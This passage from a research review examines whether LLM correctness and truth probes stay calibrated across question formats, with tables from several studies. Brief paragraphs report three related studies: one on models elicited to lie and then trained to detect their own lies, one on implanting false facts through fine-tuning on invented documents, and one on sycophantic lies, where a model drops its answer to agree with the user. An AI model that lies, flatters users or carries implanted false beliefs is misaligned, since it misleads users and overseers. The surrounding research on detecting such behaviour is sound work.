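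The estimator trained on these altered data did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than the one trained on the real answers. Question content therefore accounts for a good part, but not all, of what LoRA with a prompt can predict. Consistent with this, an estimator built from Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than one built from Llama 2 7B did, so the useful signal probably came largely from comparing the answer with the question, which another model can also do.

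These experiments bear on calibration across formats because error rates learned in one format may not hold in another. A probe might learn that the model gets 60% of chemistry questions right when given answer options. If the probe recognises chemistry questions without options, it may still give them about 0.6, even if the model now gets only 30% right. The probe could still rank chemistry below geography, because chemistry may still be harder, but its probabilities would be too high. This remains an inference, because Kapoor and colleagues did not run the swapped-answer test across formats.

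Unmodified activations can also support a better probe than their frozen one, which used only the last layer. Xi and colleagues instead chose a middle layer and reached an AUROC of 0.86 on multiple-choice MMLU with Qwen3-14B. It is unknown whether a probe that good would transfer any better between formats.

### Newer models, with one estimator per format

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, tested four newer models on the same 14,042 MMLU questions with and without options. Their method, CCPS, measures how easily a small push to the activations would change the model's answer. It starts from the last-layer vector $H_0$ that produced a token of the answer and finds the direction $d$ in which that token's probability falls fastest. It then moves the vector along this direction in five steps:

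$$H_s = H_0 + \epsilon_s d, \qquad \epsilon_s = 4, 8, 12, 16, 20.$$

At each step, the method computes the model's new prediction. It summarises the results in 75 numbers per token, such as how far the vector must move before a different token becomes the most likely. A small classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The idea is that the vector usually has to move farther to change a correct answer than an incorrect one.

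No CCPS estimator is used on both multiple-choice and open-ended answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so its classifier takes one set of 75 numbers. An open-ended answer can have up to 30 tokens, which a different network processes in sequence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained each network on answers in its own format, using the same 16 question collections as Kapoor and colleagues.

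| Model | Accuracy, options shown | Accuracy, options hidden | ECE, shown | ECE, hidden | AUROC, shown | AUROC, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 30.1% | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.6% | 45.5% | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.0% | 45.1% | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 48.5% | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

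Hiding the options lowered accuracy by 32 to 35 percentage points. An estimator that was calibrated in one format and kept each question's probability unchanged in the other would therefore have an ECE of at least 0.32. Guessing would explain only 13 to 17 points of the drop in accuracy. Some of the rest probably comes from questions that make little sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not convert MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, to open-ended form because its questions often depend on the options.

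When probes were trained separately for each format, ECE was only slightly higher on open-ended answers than on multiple-choice ones. The difference in how informative the probabilities were was larger, with open-ended answers doing worse. Compared with a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy, CCPS lowered the Brier score by roughly 0.04 to 0.06 on multiple-choice answers and by 0.01 to 0.04 on open-ended ones.

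The ECE figures are averages over MMLU's subjects, some with only 100 questions. Such small samples inflate binned ECE, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 0.030 that Xi and colleagues report for the multiple-choice version.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also retrained Kapoor's LoRA method with its correctness prompt on the newer models, separately for each format. Its AUROC was higher without options for all four models (for example, 0.71 compared with 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B), so the open-ended format was not harder for every estimator. Its ECE was between 0.08 and 0.12 in both formats for three of the models. It was poorly calibrated on Qwen2.5-32B, with an ECE of 0.45 with options and 0.23 without them. The success of LoRA with a prompt on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B may therefore not carry over to other models, even when the format stays the same.

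Frozen probes did far worse in this study than in Kapoor's. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained small neural networks on three layers, and AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51 in both formats for every model, probably because the training failed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 30% of the open-ended questions correctly. One probe had an accuracy of 30% on these answers, the same as if it had called every answer correct, and another had 67%, close to the 70% it would get by calling every answer incorrect. Other researchers have trained useful frozen probes on MMLU, so these scores are weak evidence about what the activations contain.

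### High accuracy in a format can come from the text

A probe that works well in two formats separately may still rely on different information in each. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much activations add to the information already available from the prompt and the output. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to recall its catalogue number. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions by letter.

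The two tasks differ in both format and what counts as an error. In the recall task, a response counted as an error only if it contained a number that was not in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong technique was not an error. In the multiple-choice task, any answer that did not match the key was an error.

Li and colleagues built a predictor from five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its length and layout, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added the score from a logistic probe on the activations and measured how much AUROC rose.

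| Model and task | AUROC, activations alone | AUROC, text and output signals | AUROC, both | Gain from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen, multiple-choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Llama, multiple-choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The probe appeared to work much better on open-ended recall than on multiple choice, but it added far less to what could be predicted from the response text alone. For Qwen, a classifier using only the catalogue numbers in the response reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could occur in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could succeed by learning which ones were invented. A probe that had learned this could not use it on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is just a letter.

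Part of Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions arose because the comparison predictor lacked the model's full responses. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full response to the predictor, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually replied with just a letter, and its gain hardly changed.

The difference between the tasks also looks smaller when each gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement. On recall, the activations closed about 14% of the gap between the other signals' AUROC and a perfect score. On multiple-choice questions, with the full response included, they closed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The activations may therefore have been about equally useful in both tasks, even though the gain on recall looked negligible because the scores were already so close to 1.

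Li and colleagues did not measure calibration or transfer, and their results don't allow a clean comparison between formats because the subject and grading rule also changed. The results are mainly a reason not to predict transfer from AUROC measured separately in each format.

### Why the two directions may differ

None of these studies tested why the move from multiple-choice to open-ended answers is harder. The training data may partly explain the difference in ECE. Khanmohammadi and colleagues rebuilt Kapoor's training collection in both formats and recorded how often each model answered correctly. The table compares accuracy on the training answers with accuracy on MMLU in the opposite format.

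| Model | Multiple-choice training → open-ended MMLU | Gap | Open-ended training → multiple-choice MMLU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% → 30.1% | 37.7 points | 49.5% → 64.4% | 14.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.0% → 45.5% | 35.5 points | 62.9% → 77.6% | 14.7 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.8% → 45.1% | 36.7 points | 56.8% → 80.0% | 23.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.3% → 48.5% | 35.8 points | 65.2% → 81.8% | 16.6 points |

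An estimator that always gave its training accuracy as the probability would have an ECE of about 0.36 going from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, and between 0.15 and 0.23 going the other way. The difference arises because MMLU is harder for these models than the training questions, especially without options. In the move to open-ended MMLU, the harder subjects and the missing options both lower accuracy. In the move to multiple-choice MMLU, the subjects lower accuracy but the options raise it, so the two effects partly cancel. Training on MMLU in one format and testing on new MMLU questions in the other would give this estimator about the same ECE in both directions.

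Kapoor's six models are different, so the exact gaps in that study are unknown, and real estimators do more than repeat their training accuracy. When the format stays the same, an estimator's probabilities can fall along with a large drop in accuracy. Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied their multiple-choice CCPS estimators to MMLU-Pro, where accuracy was 25 to 30 points lower than on MMLU, and ECE was only 0.042 to 0.046. On harder questions, a model usually divides its probability more evenly among the answer letters, and CCPS uses that spread as evidence. Nobody has shown that an estimator trained on letters can adjust to harder questions in the same way when there are no answer options.

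Grading errors could make open-ended answers look harder to predict. Kapoor and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with human graders on five MMLU subjects. The accuracy it calculated for the model differed from the human figure by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in anatomy and elementary mathematics. Suppose the grader reverses a fraction $e$ of grades at random and half of the answers are correct. An estimator whose true AUROC is $A$ then appears to have

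$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A-0.5).$$

With $e = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. The same errors harm ranking less when they occur in the training data, because a probability $p$ learned from such grades becomes $e + (1-2e)p$, which preserves the order of the answers. Grading errors therefore lower the measured AUROC more after a move to open-ended answers than after a move away from them. But they also affect an estimator trained on open-ended answers, so they can't explain why the frozen probe did worse when trained on multiple-choice answers.

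The model answers different questions correctly in each format, but that doesn't explain the asymmetry on its own either, since the mismatch is the same whichever format the probe is trained on. Answer length is another possible cause, since a letter is much shorter than a written answer. Kapoor and colleagues found no consistent relationship between answer length and estimated probability for their fine-tuned estimators, but they did not report the same check for the frozen probe.

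A more plausible explanation for the loss of ranking is that the two kinds of training teach an estimator to use different evidence. An estimator trained on multiple-choice questions can learn to measure how clearly one option stands out from the other three, but it cannot make that comparison when the options are hidden. An estimator trained on open-ended answers has to assess whether a particular answer fits the question, and it can do the same on a multiple-choice question because the prompt includes the text of the chosen option. The results for LoRA with a prompt are consistent with this explanation, since in both formats that estimator is asked whether the answer is correct. The results do not show whether it responds to correctness itself or to whether the model treats its own answer as correct, the distinction in Lu's example of the wrong multiplication.

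## Do probes trained on true/false statements give calibrated probabilities for questions?

Truth probes trained on simple statements can rank answers to questions usefully, but there is little evidence that their probabilities stay calibrated. Bao and colleagues ran the fullest test, training probes on statements such as "The salmon is a fish" and applying them to exam and trivia questions. If probes stayed calibrated under this kind of transfer, researchers could train one probe on clearly labelled statements that are easy to produce and use its probabilities in every format.

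### Four probes trained on simple statements

The training statements, some of them negated, covered six topics: animal classes, city locations, chemical element symbols, inventors' home countries, English translations of Spanish words, and assorted scientific facts. Bao and colleagues ran the statements through Llama-3.1-8B and stored the last token's vector from the layer where the vectors for true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

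Bao and colleagues then trained four kinds of probe on these vectors: the logistic regression described earlier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, a mass-mean probe and a linear support vector machine (SVM). The mass-mean probe's direction is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. The SVM places the boundary between true and false statements where it leaves the widest margin. It gives distances from that boundary, so they converted these to probabilities by Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid curve to labelled cases. They fitted the curve to training statements, not to questions.

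A control experiment showed that the probes depended on what the model had learned. On statements about animals, all four had an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Even among statements, transfer depended on the model. In Llama-2-7B, probes trained only on affirmative statements did not rank negated statements better than chance on any of the six topics. They did so on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. For the tests on questions, they trained the probes on affirmative and negated statements together.

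### Results on questions

For the multiple-choice test, Bao and colleagues took 50 MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects and made two cases from each question, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The prompt listed all four options and ended with the letter of that case's answer. For TriviaQA, the prompt had no options, and the model wrote 20 answers to each question.

The researchers also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt and extended the test to three tasks where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt: SciQ (science questions with options), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and XSum (one-sentence news summaries). The paper plots AUROC, ECE and Brier scores as bars without printed values, so the table gives only the direction of the changes.

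| Test data | Change to the prompt | Effect on ranking | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Five examples added | Generally better | No improvement for any probe |
| TriviaQA | 20 examples instead of five | Generally better | Better only for the SVM |
| SciQ | Three examples added | Better for most probes | Worse for logistic regression |
| BoolQ | One example added | Better for most probes | Worse for logistic regression and the neural network |
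| XSum | One to three examples added | Better for most probes | Worse for the mass-mean probe |

The SVM had the best ranking and calibration on MMLU and TriviaQA, and the best Brier scores on the other three datasets. Bao and colleagues attribute this partly to its Platt scaling. That is plausible, but the other probes did not get the same correction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SVM's direction from that of the scaling.

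On MMLU, a prompt with two correct examples followed by three incorrect ones gave nearly the same results as a prompt with five correct ones. The probes therefore seem to respond to the last answer in the prompt, with the examples serving mainly to show what the task is.

More surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU itself generally had a lower AUROC on new MMLU questions than probes trained on simple statements. One likely reason is that the model does not know many of the exam answers, so its activations often do not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The training set also had only about 4,000 cases, roughly one for each of the 4,096 entries in a Llama-3.1-8B activation vector, so a linear probe could easily fit accidental patterns. This result doesn't show that statements are better training data in general.

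### Why ranking can improve while calibration gets worse

Bao and colleagues suggest that the probes became overconfident when examples improved their ranking but worsened their calibration. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of the cases are true and that the sum $z$ inside the probe's sigmoid is normally distributed, with mean $m$ for true cases, mean $-m$ for false ones and standard deviation $s$ in both groups. By Bayes' rule, the right probability for a case with sum $z$ is

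$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid z) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2m}{s^2}\,z\right).$$

The probe outputs $\sigma(z)$, so it is calibrated only if $s^2 = 2m$. Its AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Ranking depends on $m/s$ and calibration on $m/s^2$, so either can improve while the other gets worse. The numbers below are invented.

| Data | $m$ | $s$ | AUROC | Probe's output at $z = 4$ | Right probability at $z = 4$ | ECE |
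|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 8 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Questions, no examples | 2 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Questions, with examples | 4 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The probe is calibrated on statements because true and false statements are easy to separate, so nearly every statement with a sum of 4 is true. On questions, true and false cases overlap much more, but the probe still converts a sum of 4 into a probability of 0.98. Adding examples moves the two groups farther apart and raises AUROC. It also spreads the sums out, which makes the probabilities more extreme than the better ranking justifies.

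*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a probe performing near chance can have a low ECE trivially, which makes the Brier score a safer summary. A rise in ECE after a prompt change may therefore mean that a weak probe has started to give informative but overconfident probabilities.

### Adding options to yes/no questions

BoolQ gives the cleanest comparison between formats in Bao and colleagues' study. Their prompts contained the same passage, question and supplied answer, with or without a list of the two options, "Yes" and "No". In both conditions, half of the supplied answers were correct, so a calibrated probe's average output should be 0.5. Its individual probabilities may still change if the list makes the activations more informative.

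Listing the options generally improved ranking on Llama-3.1-8B but made both ranking and calibration worse on Mistral-7B. Bao and colleagues attribute the worse results to the weaker model's difficulty interpreting the options. The questions already call for a yes or a no, so the list adds almost no information. Even a trivial change of format can therefore harm a truth probe's calibration on some models.

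The BoolQ test is still much milder than hiding the options of an MMLU question, where the model has to produce a different kind of answer and is right far less often. In the BoolQ test, the experimenter supplied the answer, so listing the options could not change whether it was correct.

### What filtering the model's own answers shows

Bao and colleagues also used the SVM probe to filter answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to TriviaQA questions, keeping those with a probability above 0.5. Of the sampled answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were correct. The other figures in the table are calculated from these percentages for 10,000 answers.

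| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,141 | 2,885 | 8,026 |
| Rejected | 388 | 1,586 | 1,974 |
| Total | 5,529 | 4,471 | 10,000 |

The probe accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the incorrect ones. Only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was informative. Acceptance was much less informative, and discarding the rejected answers reduced the error rate only from 45% to 36%.

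These figures show useful ranking, but they don't show whether the probe was calibrated, because they depend only on whether each probability was above 0.5. If the probe had given every accepted answer a probability of 0.64 and every rejected answer 0.20, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated. If it had given the accepted answers 0.95 instead, it would have accepted the same answers, but its ECE would have been about 0.25.

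The figures also pool answers to different questions, so part of the improvement may come from selecting easier questions, as with Xi and colleagues' pooled AUROC.

### Supplied answers and the model's own mistakes

The high acceptance rate for wrong answers points to a difference between the training statements and the answers a model generates. If $\pi$ is the share of correct answers in the test data and $s$ is now the probe's score, Bayes' rule gives

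$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{\Pr(s \mid \text{correct})}{\Pr(s \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The last factor is the effect of the share of correct answers, described earlier. For generated answers it depends on the model's accuracy, but for a balanced set of supplied answers it is always 1.

This factor hardly matters in the TriviaQA test. The share of correct answers was 55%, so correcting for it would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.55. The correction would also lead the probe to accept more answers, but it was already accepting too many wrong ones.

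The first factor on the right of the equation explains more. The probe accepted 93% of correct answers and 65% of incorrect ones, a ratio of only 1.44. A false training statement, such as "The Spanish word 'con' means 'to speak'", can be far from anything the model would write. But the model gave some probability to any wrong answer sampled from it, so such an answer tends to look plausible on the same evidence the probe uses. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked models to judge their own answers in true/false form.

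This effect can be large. If the TriviaQA probe had accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, with everything else unchanged, 85% of the accepted answers would have been correct instead of 64%. A probability estimated from wrong answers that are easy to spot will therefore be too high when the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes. Adjusting for the share of correct answers can't correct for this, because the scores of the wrong answers have changed too.

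Bao and colleagues' MMLU test lies between these cases. The exam writers made the wrong options tempting, but the researchers supplied one whether or not the model would have picked it. A probe that is well calibrated on these pairs could still be poorly calibrated on the letters the model chooses, because every wrong letter would be one the model chose over the correct one. The study did not compare the two.

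Correctness probes trained on generated answers avoid the mismatch. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's own answers, and it averaged an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.115 over several open-ended datasets. This shows that low calibration error is achievable on open-ended answers, but not how much training on statements harms calibration, because Bao and colleagues used a different model, layer and questions.

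Training on a model's own text doesn't solve every transfer problem. In 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described an experiment in which researchers elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The experiment tested fine-tuned models rather than probes, and lies rather than mistakes, but the result weakens the idea that detectors fail to transfer only because researchers train them on text the model did not write.

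### From two-choice questions to chat

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) encountered a format problem in *Believe It or Not*, a study of whether a model can be made to believe false facts. They taught Llama 3.3 70B claims such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law", in some cases by fine-tuning it on invented documents, then used truth probes to test whether it represented the claims as true.

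Slocum and colleagues trained the probes on 200 true and false cases in chat form, not on bare statements. Each case described something, such as an airline, offered two categories for it, and ended with the assistant choosing one. The probes also worked well on simple true/false statements. Slocum and colleagues then applied them to text about the implanted facts in two new formats, a multiple-choice question ending in an answer letter and a short chat in which the assistant stated the true or the false version in its own words.

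For each kind of text, Slocum and colleagues measured how often the probes classed the false version of a fact as true and the true version as false. After fine-tuning, this happened often on multiple-choice questions and somewhat less often on chats. But the probes also made many of these errors on chats when applied to the unmodified model, which had never been taught the false facts. The researchers therefore suggest that the probes generalise less well to chat, so the chat errors after fine-tuning may not mean that the model partly believed the false facts.

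A few of the false facts concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the unmodified model could not have known they were false. Those facts appeared in both formats, though, so they don't easily explain why results were worse in the chat format. The study counted classifications and did not report ECE or Brier scores, so the size of the error in the probabilities is unknown. The comparison with an unmodified model is still useful, because without it a probe failure could be mistaken for a change in what the model represents as true.

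The position of the false claim may be part of the problem. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. A multiple-choice case ends on the letter that makes it true or false, but a chat reply can continue after the false claim.

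### Earlier evidence and the dispute over a general truth direction

Researchers compared probes with models' stated answers on question–answer pairs before they tested calibration across formats. A model may answer "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its activations gives a higher probability to "no". Researchers studying such disagreements in 2023 found that probes often did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct. A disagreement is therefore not necessarily evidence that the model is hiding an answer it knows. The finding supports using probes on question–answer pairs, but it does not show that a probe trained on statements would have the same advantage.

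In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared how well probes transferred between 18 datasets on Llama-2-13b-chat, now an old model. The datasets had three main formats: questions with two choices, questions with a proposed answer followed by a phrase about how plausible the answer was, and simple statements. The study trained about 1,500 probes, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 training datasets and ten layers.

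It measured recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes had an average recovered accuracy above 80%. The best one, a difference-in-means probe trained on two-choice questions from DBpedia, recovered 92.8%. Slocum and colleagues later used the same source.

The measure can make weak transfer look strong. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is right 62% of the time, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, recovers 81% of that accuracy. The write-up omits the accuracies used for comparison, though its author considered them sensible.

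The author grouped datasets by how well probes transferred between them, and the groups matched the three formats. Format could explain this, but datasets in different formats also came from different papers and covered different subjects. The author suggests that probes may have adapted to the token at which a text becomes true or false, and that the added phrase about plausibility would disrupt this.

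None of these results measure calibration, because adding 0.3 to every score would not have changed them. Where a dataset had several answers to the same question, the study checked only whether the correct one scored higher. For other datasets, it chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on each one. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) has the same limitation. It trained probes on more than 40 datasets from 17 kinds of task and reported that they were more accurate on unfamiliar tasks than prompting the model or using its token probabilities.

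Researchers still disagree about whether models have one truth direction for all tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that the directions differ from task to task. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined some older transfer results by comparing probes with a classifier that used only the wording. Probes trained on number comparisons, such as "larger than" and "smaller than", were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, where the wording classifier was at chance, so some transfer depends on more than shared wording.

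But in the same re-examination, a probe trained on "larger than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model was only 7% accurate on a very similar dataset of "smaller than" statements, and the equivalent probe in a 70-billion-parameter model was 55% accurate. The first probe got almost every label backwards, so its calibration would have been worse the more confident its probabilities were.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation that could reconcile these findings: a model has some directions that separate true from false in many domains and others that do so in only one or a few. A probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of both kinds and fail on other domains, even though a more general direction exists.

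Ying and colleagues found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, generalised well to the other four. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its original answer to an MMLU science question to agree with the user. The labels in that test recorded whether the model had changed its answer to please the user, not whether the answer was correct, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of format. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Mixing formats in the training data might improve a truth probe's ranking in the same way, but the study measured only ranking and accuracy. A probe that works in every domain can still need a different correction to its probabilities in each one.

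## Does a probe read after the question predict the same thing as one read after the answer?

A probe read after the question can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, because the model hasn't answered yet, while a probe read after the answer can estimate whether that particular answer is correct. If the model's answers vary between attempts, the two probabilities should differ even when both probes are calibrated. Comparing a multiple-choice probe read before the answer letter with an open-ended probe read after the answer therefore changes what the probe predicts as well as the question format.

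### The chance of a correct answer and the correctness of one answer

How much a model's answers to a question vary depends on how software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the question gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

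Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, give the two targets separate names. Let $C(x,y)$ be the grade of answer $y$ to question $x$, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Response calibration compares a score with this grade. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question,

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,C(x,y)\,],$$

which is the share of correct answers if the model answered $x$ over and over without limit. Under greedy decoding, $\mu(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so the targets coincide and the two kinds of probe differ only in the evidence available to them.

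Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets six right, and its expected accuracy is also 0.6. The table compares three scores for these answers.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC among the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question score: 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Imperfect answer score: 0.8 for five answers, four of them right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of them right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
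| Perfect answer score: 1 for the right answers, 0 for the wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three are calibrated, but only the perfect score minimises the Brier score, which is why Yang and colleagues call it the optimum for response calibration. So a low ECE isn't enough to identify which target a probe estimates. The Brier score and the AUROC within a question are more informative.

Ideal scores for the two targets obey a simple rule. The question score equals the average of the answer scores over all the answers the model might give:

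$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, y)\,].$$

In the table, five scores of 0.8 and five of 0.4 average 0.6, as do six ones and four zeros.

### Using one score in place of the other

A question score can't help a user choose among several answers to the same question, because they all get the same number. It is also calibrated only for an answer drawn at random, whereas many systems use greedy decoding or take the most common of several answers. If the six right answers in the example are identical and the four wrong ones all differ, the most common answer is right. Over many such questions, the score would be 0.6 but the accuracy would be 100%. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer six times and the right one four times, the question score would be 0.4, but the most common answer would always be wrong.

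Conversely, scores read after one answer are too extreme when used to predict a new answer to the same question. If the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a perfect probe gives a wrong answer a score of 0, but the next answer to that question still has a 60% chance of being right. Using these scores to predict new answers would give an ECE of $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

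Repeated attempts can make this worse. The chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\mu)^k,$$

which is 0.97 for four attempts when $\mu = 0.6$. A user who put the wrong answer's score of 0 into the formula would expect the model to fail however often it tried.

Yang and colleagues measured this error on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three models: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They predicted pass@k for each problem, once from a perfect score for a single answer and once from a linear probe read at the end of the question. On Qwen3-8B, the mean squared errors for one attempt were similar, at 0.054 for the perfect score and 0.048 for the probe. For 64 attempts, the perfect score's error rose to 0.149 and the probe's fell to 0.021. The other two models showed the same pattern.

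The results for one attempt also show how far apart the targets were. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any set of question scores,

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{Brier}_{\text{response}}] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i).$$

The last term is the average variance of the grades. It is 0.24 for the question in the example, but only about 0.03 to 0.05 on MATH-500, as estimated from the perfect answer score's error for one attempt. The models must have solved most of these problems nearly always or nearly never, so confusing the targets did little harm for a single attempt. The equation also means that Brier scores from the two kinds of study aren't comparable. If the variance averages 0.15, a question-token probe with a capability Brier score of 0.05 would have a response Brier score of 0.20.

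### The "I know" predictor

Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of this kind in 2022. For each trivia question, their model wrote 30 sampled answers. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know". Minimising the cross-entropy over these copies is the same as using a single soft label of $20/30 \approx 0.67$, because the average loss

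$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log p - \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-p)$$

is smallest at $p = 2/3$.

The predictor was an extra output read at the last token of the question. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with it, which changed the activations, so it is not a correctness probe. It was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They also tested it on arithmetic, story completion (LAMBADA), short Python programs and GSM8K word problems. They compared it with a version trained on every task except GSM8K. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

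| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked questions even better than it did on trivia, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. Adding arithmetic to the training data lowered the Brier score to 0.042, although AUROC was already high and had little room to improve.

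Both failed on LAMBADA. The predictor gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than always predicting 0.5 would give. The low Brier scores on GSM8K are less impressive than they look, because the model got most of those problems wrong, so low forecasts were usually close to the truth. Broader training improved both measures on GSM8K, but it also made a mostly underconfident predictor overconfident.

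All five tasks are open-ended, so these results test transfer between tasks, not between formats. They still give reason for caution about transfer between formats, because a question-token predictor can keep an AUROC above 0.9 while its probabilities become poorly calibrated.

The predictor also responded to information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it gave 18%. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, it gave 78%, though it had not been trained on such prompts. Helpful hints raised its scores on GSM8K. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised them less, and hints copied from other problems lowered them. Multiple-choice options also add information to the prompt, so they might change a question-token score too, but Kadavath and colleagues did not test that.

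Part of the score reflected how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor for each of two 12-billion-parameter models and compared scores on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Each predictor's score averaged about 0.47 on questions that only its own model got right and about 0.41 on questions that only the other model got right. The difference shows that the predictors learned a little that was specific to their own model.

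### Question-token probes and mathematics

Later work has left the model unchanged. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained mass-mean probes, which Bao and colleagues also used, to separate trivia questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong. The probes used the activations at the last token of each question.

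These probes ranked new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83. Without retraining, they reached 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. The researchers did not convert the scores to probabilities, so these results don't measure calibration. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, to keep lucky guesses out of the labels.

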